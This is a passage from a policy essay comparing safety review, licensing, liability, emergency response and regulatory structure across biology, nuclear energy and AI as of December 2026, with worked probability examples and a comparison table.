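Even a good reviewer leaves some risk. Suppose one safety case in ten hides a serious flaw and the reviewer catches 80% of those without rejecting any sound ones. The share of approved cases that still contain a flaw is

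(0.1 × 0.2) / (0.1 × 0.2 + 0.9) ≈ 2.2%

Review has removed most of the flawed cases, but not enough to justify a claim that catastrophe is a one-in-a-million event.

The American policy on biological research creates a single federal panel to review borderline projects. Its members must have no conflicts of interest, and it should normally answer within 90 days. It may also audit up to a quarter of scientists' statements that their work is not dangerous, so someone who made three false statements would have at most a 58% chance of being audited (1 − 0.75³). But the agencies that fund the research set up the panel, and it only makes recommendations to them. The agencies' power to stop work comes from the funding they provide. Institutions that take federal money for life sciences must also check their privately funded projects and report any dangerous ones, while laboratories with no federal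 money are strongly encouraged, but not required, to do the same.

Nuclear licensing is moving towards faster decisions. One of the executive orders of May 2025 required the American regulator to decide on new reactors within 18 months and to cut its independent advisory committee to the legal minimum. Another expanded the Energy Department's role in authorising test reactors, although that department also promotes nuclear power. Shorter reviews need not be worse, since some past delays had little to do with safety. But a deadline is dangerous if questions that remain unanswered when it arrives count in the applicant's favour.

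No AI developer needs a licence to release a model in the United States or the EU. EU rules for general-purpose models began to apply in August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce them since August 2026. It can demand information, test a model, order a company to restrict or withdraw it, and fine the company up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. This is the strongest power to stop AI under current biology, energy or AI law, but the Commission would normally use it after a model's release.

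The White House accord of September 2026 is much weaker. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (Associated Press, September 2026) reported that six companies had agreed to internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. The agreement is voluntary, so an auditor who found a serious problem could not legally stop the company from going ahead.

### Liability and insurance

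A company that would go bankrupt after a disaster has too little reason to prevent one, so liability works better if many companies share it. The American nuclear industry has done this for decades. Each plant's owner buys $500 million of insurance. If an accident costs more than that, the owners must pay up to about $166 million for each reactor they run. With 95 reactors, the total is

$0.5 billion + 95 × $0.166 billion ≈ $16.3 billion

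Every owner of a nuclear plant might have to pay for another's accident, so each has a reason to care how the others run their plants. After Three Mile Island, utilities set up an institute that inspects every American nuclear plant, and the industry's insurer considers the institute's ratings when setting premiums.

DNA suppliers and AI developers could copy the arrangement, as both already worry that one careless competitor could bring restrictions on everybody. It would not pay for a catastrophe, since ten AI developers promising $1 billion each could cover only 1% of a trillion-dollar loss. The main benefit would be to give rivals who understand the technology a financial stake in one another's safety.

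Biology's newest liability rules punish false statements more than accidents. Compliance with the new American research and DNA policies affects whether the government pays, so falsely certifying compliance can lead to a fraud claim. The law allows triple damages for such claims and gives whistleblowers a share. For AI, a new EU law makes producers liable for harm from defective software even if no one proves negligence, but only for products sold after 9 December 2026. A White House task force had made recommendations on liability for cyberattacks by late November, according to Newsroom America.

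Insurance moves a loss from one party to another, and it prevents losses only if the premium depends on how carefully the insured party behaves. Ziosi and colleagues therefore exclude transferring and accepting risk from their definition of mitigation. A standard should not let a company count an insurance policy as a safeguard.

### Capacity to respond and recover

After Fukushima, American nuclear companies bought portable pumps and generators for their plants and stored more at two shared depots, in Memphis and Phoenix. The depots can deliver equipment to any American plant within about 24 hours. Because the equipment isn't tied to a predicted accident, it is useful even in accidents that nobody has thought of.

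Speed matters even more in an epidemic. If infections double every week, acting four weeks earlier means one-sixteenth as many cases to deal with. In 2003, Singapore began quarantining people within a month of its first SARS case and ended the outbreak within 11 weeks. But responders first have to identify the pathogen. Homeland Security Newswire's *Enhancing Border Biosecurity in the Age of AI-Enabled Biology* warns that American border agents can seize suspicious biological material but have no standard procedure for identifying it.

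Measures to prevent an outbreak can also make it harder to respond to one. Infection Control Today's *Experts Question New Gain-of-Function Policy* (2026) reports fears that the July restrictions will leave the country less prepared for outbreaks, because some of the affected research helps scientists recognise and treat new diseases. The policy permits work on vaccines and drugs against biological weapons, and allows a faster review in emergencies. Whether these provisions are enough depends on how the funding agencies interpret the policy.

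A company can switch off an AI model on its own servers, but not a stolen copy or one it has published for anyone to download. Hospitals and power companies would therefore need to be able to work without AI, and to practise doing so while they still employ people who know how. No field has prepared much for the worst case, in which survivors would have to rebuild industry with no outside help.

### The three fields in December 2026

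| Requirement | Biology | Energy | AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defence in depth | Layers of containment, but no general single-failure test | Reactor safety systems must survive any single failure | Developers choose their own layers |
| Security against misuse | US rules on DNA screening cover federally funded buyers, fully from October 2027 | Armed guards and mock attacks at US reactors | EU law requires security for the most capable models, while US developers mostly set their own |
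| Reporting | 24 hours for federally funded US research that may be in the banned category | 1 to 24 hours for US reactors | 15 days in California, or 24 hours in an emergency, and 72 hours in New York from January 2027 |
| Review and power to stop | A federal panel advises the agencies that fund US research | Nobody may build or run a commercial US reactor without a licence | No licence, but the EU can restrict or withdraw a model |
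| Liability | US penalties for false certificates, and ordinary lawsuits | Compulsory insurance and a shared US fund of about $16 billion | EU liability for defective software, and ordinary lawsuits elsewhere |
| Response | Disease monitoring, quarantine and vaccines | Shared emergency equipment | Companies can switch off their own servers, but not copies elsewhere |

Reactors have the strictest requirements in almost every row, although they are the least able of the three to cause a global catastrophe. This makes historical sense because reactor accidents were visible and owners needed permission to build. A common standard would mostly have to bring the riskiest biology and AI closer to what nuclear operators already do, and it would give little reason to tighten the rules on reactors.

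### When one field relies on another

AI may help people design dangerous organisms, but the American policies divide the problem between biologists and computer scientists. The July policy allows purely computational research, even if it produces the design of a new germ, unless the research involves a foreign country, institution or person on a government list. The rules apply once somebody proposes to make the germ. Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) notes that the government will instead set up a group to monitor how AI and biology are being combined.

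This relies heavily on DNA screening, which AI may also weaken. Most screening programs compare orders with known pathogens and toxins. Gammack warns that AI can redesign a sequence so that it looks unfamiliar but does the same harm. Microsoft researchers showed in 2025 that existing programs missed many redesigned toxins. After updates, the programs caught about 97% of the designs most likely to work, though the researchers tested the designs only on computers.

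People in one field may also rely on another field's safeguards. An AI developer might argue that DNA suppliers would stop anyone its model helped, while the suppliers assume that AI models refuse to help. If each safeguard independently stops 90% of attackers, 1% get past both. If each stops only 70% because the people running it trust the other, 9% get past. Separate regulators would each see a reasonable safety case and miss that it depends on the other, so one of them would have to check both.

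An attacker could also use AI to break into the computers that run an electricity grid, and the grid's operator may not know what the newest models can do. A developer that finds this ability in its model should have to warn grid operators, even though they work in a different industry.

### Protecting against both accidents and attackers

A measure that prevents accidents can help attackers. Suppose a laboratory keeps the only sample of a valuable virus at one site, with a 1% chance each year of losing it and a 1% chance each year that someone steals it. If it keeps samples at three similar sites, the chance of losing all of them falls to one in a million, but the chance that someone steals at least one rises to about 3%. Backup copies of an AI model also protect against loss but make theft more likely.

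Openness creates the same difficulty. Airlines became safer partly by telling their competitors about mistakes, but a public list of DNA suppliers that failed a test would help an attacker choose where to order. A standard could require operators to report all weaknesses but publish only those that an attacker could not use. The American nuclear regulator, for example, already publishes most of its safety findings but keeps many details of security failures secret. This secrecy prevents outsiders from checking whether anyone has fixed the problem.

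Rules can also lead honest people to break them. Homeland Security Newswire's list of threats includes AI-designed organisms, laboratory accidents, and researchers with legitimate projects who evade transport rules to avoid delays. An inspector who treated those researchers as terrorists would learn little about why they broke the rules, and shortening the delays might stop the evasion.

### When nothing can be recalled

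A carmaker can recall cars with faulty brakes. If the fault kills ten people a month and the recall takes three months, about 30 people die. If recall were impossible and people kept using the cars for 50 years, 6,000 would die. A released organism or a published AI model is closer to the second case, and the harm from an organism that spreads could grow every month.

After an irreversible accident, reporting and liability come too late, and response may only slow the damage. The most important requirement would therefore be that reviewers can refuse permission before anything dangerous exists, or at least before it is released. With mirror life, that means stopping work early, while the experiments are still harmless. With AI, publishing a model's weights would need a stricter review than offering the same model through a company's own servers, where the company can still change it.

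The right time to start that review is harder to determine. A developer may not know what a model can do until it is trained, and by then thieves could copy it. Reviewing every training run in advance would delay many harmless models to catch a few dangerous ones. A compromise would be to let developers train a model under strict security and then test it before more people can use it, including inside the company.

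### The burden on harmless work

If dangerous proposals are rare, most flagged proposals will be harmless. Suppose 10 of 10,000 research proposals are dangerous, and the first check flags 95% of those and 5% of the rest. It flags about 509 proposals, of which fewer than 2% are dangerous. If each flagged proposal then waits 90 days for a decision, the delays to harmless research add up to about 123 years.

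This is a strong argument against identical rules for everybody, but a single standard can cover several fields and still treat their riskiest activities differently. NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026), a draft policy from the main American funder of medical research, aims to do this within biology. It would extend safety oversight from genetically altered material to all biohazards, while removing paperwork from low-risk research. A quick first check would identify the obviously harmless work, and only the rest would need a full safety case.

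The acceptable number of false alarms should depend on how much harm a missed case could do. If each unnecessary review costs $100,000, reviewing the 500 harmless proposals costs $50 million. That would be wasteful if the dangerous proposals could at worst infect a few laboratory workers, but cheap if even one could start a pandemic.

### One regulator or several

Two international standards that already apply across industries define risk differently. ISO 31000, from the International Organization for Standardization, is a general guide to managing risk for any organisation, and defines risk as the effect of uncertainty on objectives, so a risk may be an opportunity. ISO/IEC Guide 51 is for people who write safety standards, and defines risk by the probability and severity of harm. Ziosi and colleagues prefer Guide 51 for the most capable AI systems. The difference matters because a developer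 using the ISO 31000 definition could count falling behind its competitors as a risk and weigh it against the danger to the public.

Guide 51 also lays down an order for reducing risk. Designers should remove a hazard if they can, then add protective devices, and only then rely on warnings to users. It describes three levels of standard, from general principles to rules for families of similar products to detailed rules for single products. This structure shows how several fields can share principles without sharing every rule. However, neither document sets a numerical limit or gives anyone power to stop work. Guide 51 covers misuse that a maker can predict from ordinary human behaviour, but Ziosi and colleagues think methods for predicting the misuse of advanced AI are still immature.

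A single regulator for biology, energy and AI could enforce the same principles in all three fields and would be responsible for the gaps between them, but it could also fail in all three at once. The US Atomic Energy Commission both promoted and regulated nuclear power until Congress abolished it in 1974 and separated the two jobs. Any regulator can come to share the views of the industry it oversees. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, identifies this as a risk for DNA screening, where the companies have asked for rules. If one agency oversaw all three industries, each would have a reason to try to influence it.

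Having several regulators got many Boeing 737 MAX aircraft out of the air sooner, but it did not keep the faulty design out of service, because most regulators had largely relied on the American regulator's approval instead of checking the design independently. Two crashes, in October 2018 and March 2019, killed 346 people. China grounded the aircraft the day after the second crash and dozens of countries followed, while the United States waited until the third day.

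Several regulators applying shared principles therefore seem better than a single authority, provided they do some of their own checking. Regulating biology, reactors and AI takes different expertise, and a mistake by one regulator would be less likely to spread. The main weakness is that no regulator will cover some activities, as is now the case for privately funded DNA orders in the United States. The Senate bill on DNA screening would require a review of all federal powers over biosecurity to find such gaps, and a review that included AI and energy would find more.

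The fields could share an investigator as well as principles. In American aviation, the agency that investigates crashes has no power to write rules, so it can criticise the agency that does. A similar body for all three fields could examine serious accidents, compare safety cases that rely on each other, and publish its findings. It would need the right to enter private laboratories and data centres, which their owners would probably resist.

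None of this would bind other countries. Hopkins suggests that American rules could still spread, because foreign DNA suppliers that want American customers would have to screen orders. The same pressure could work on AI developers that want to sell in Europe. It would have little effect on government laboratories, because they don't sell products.
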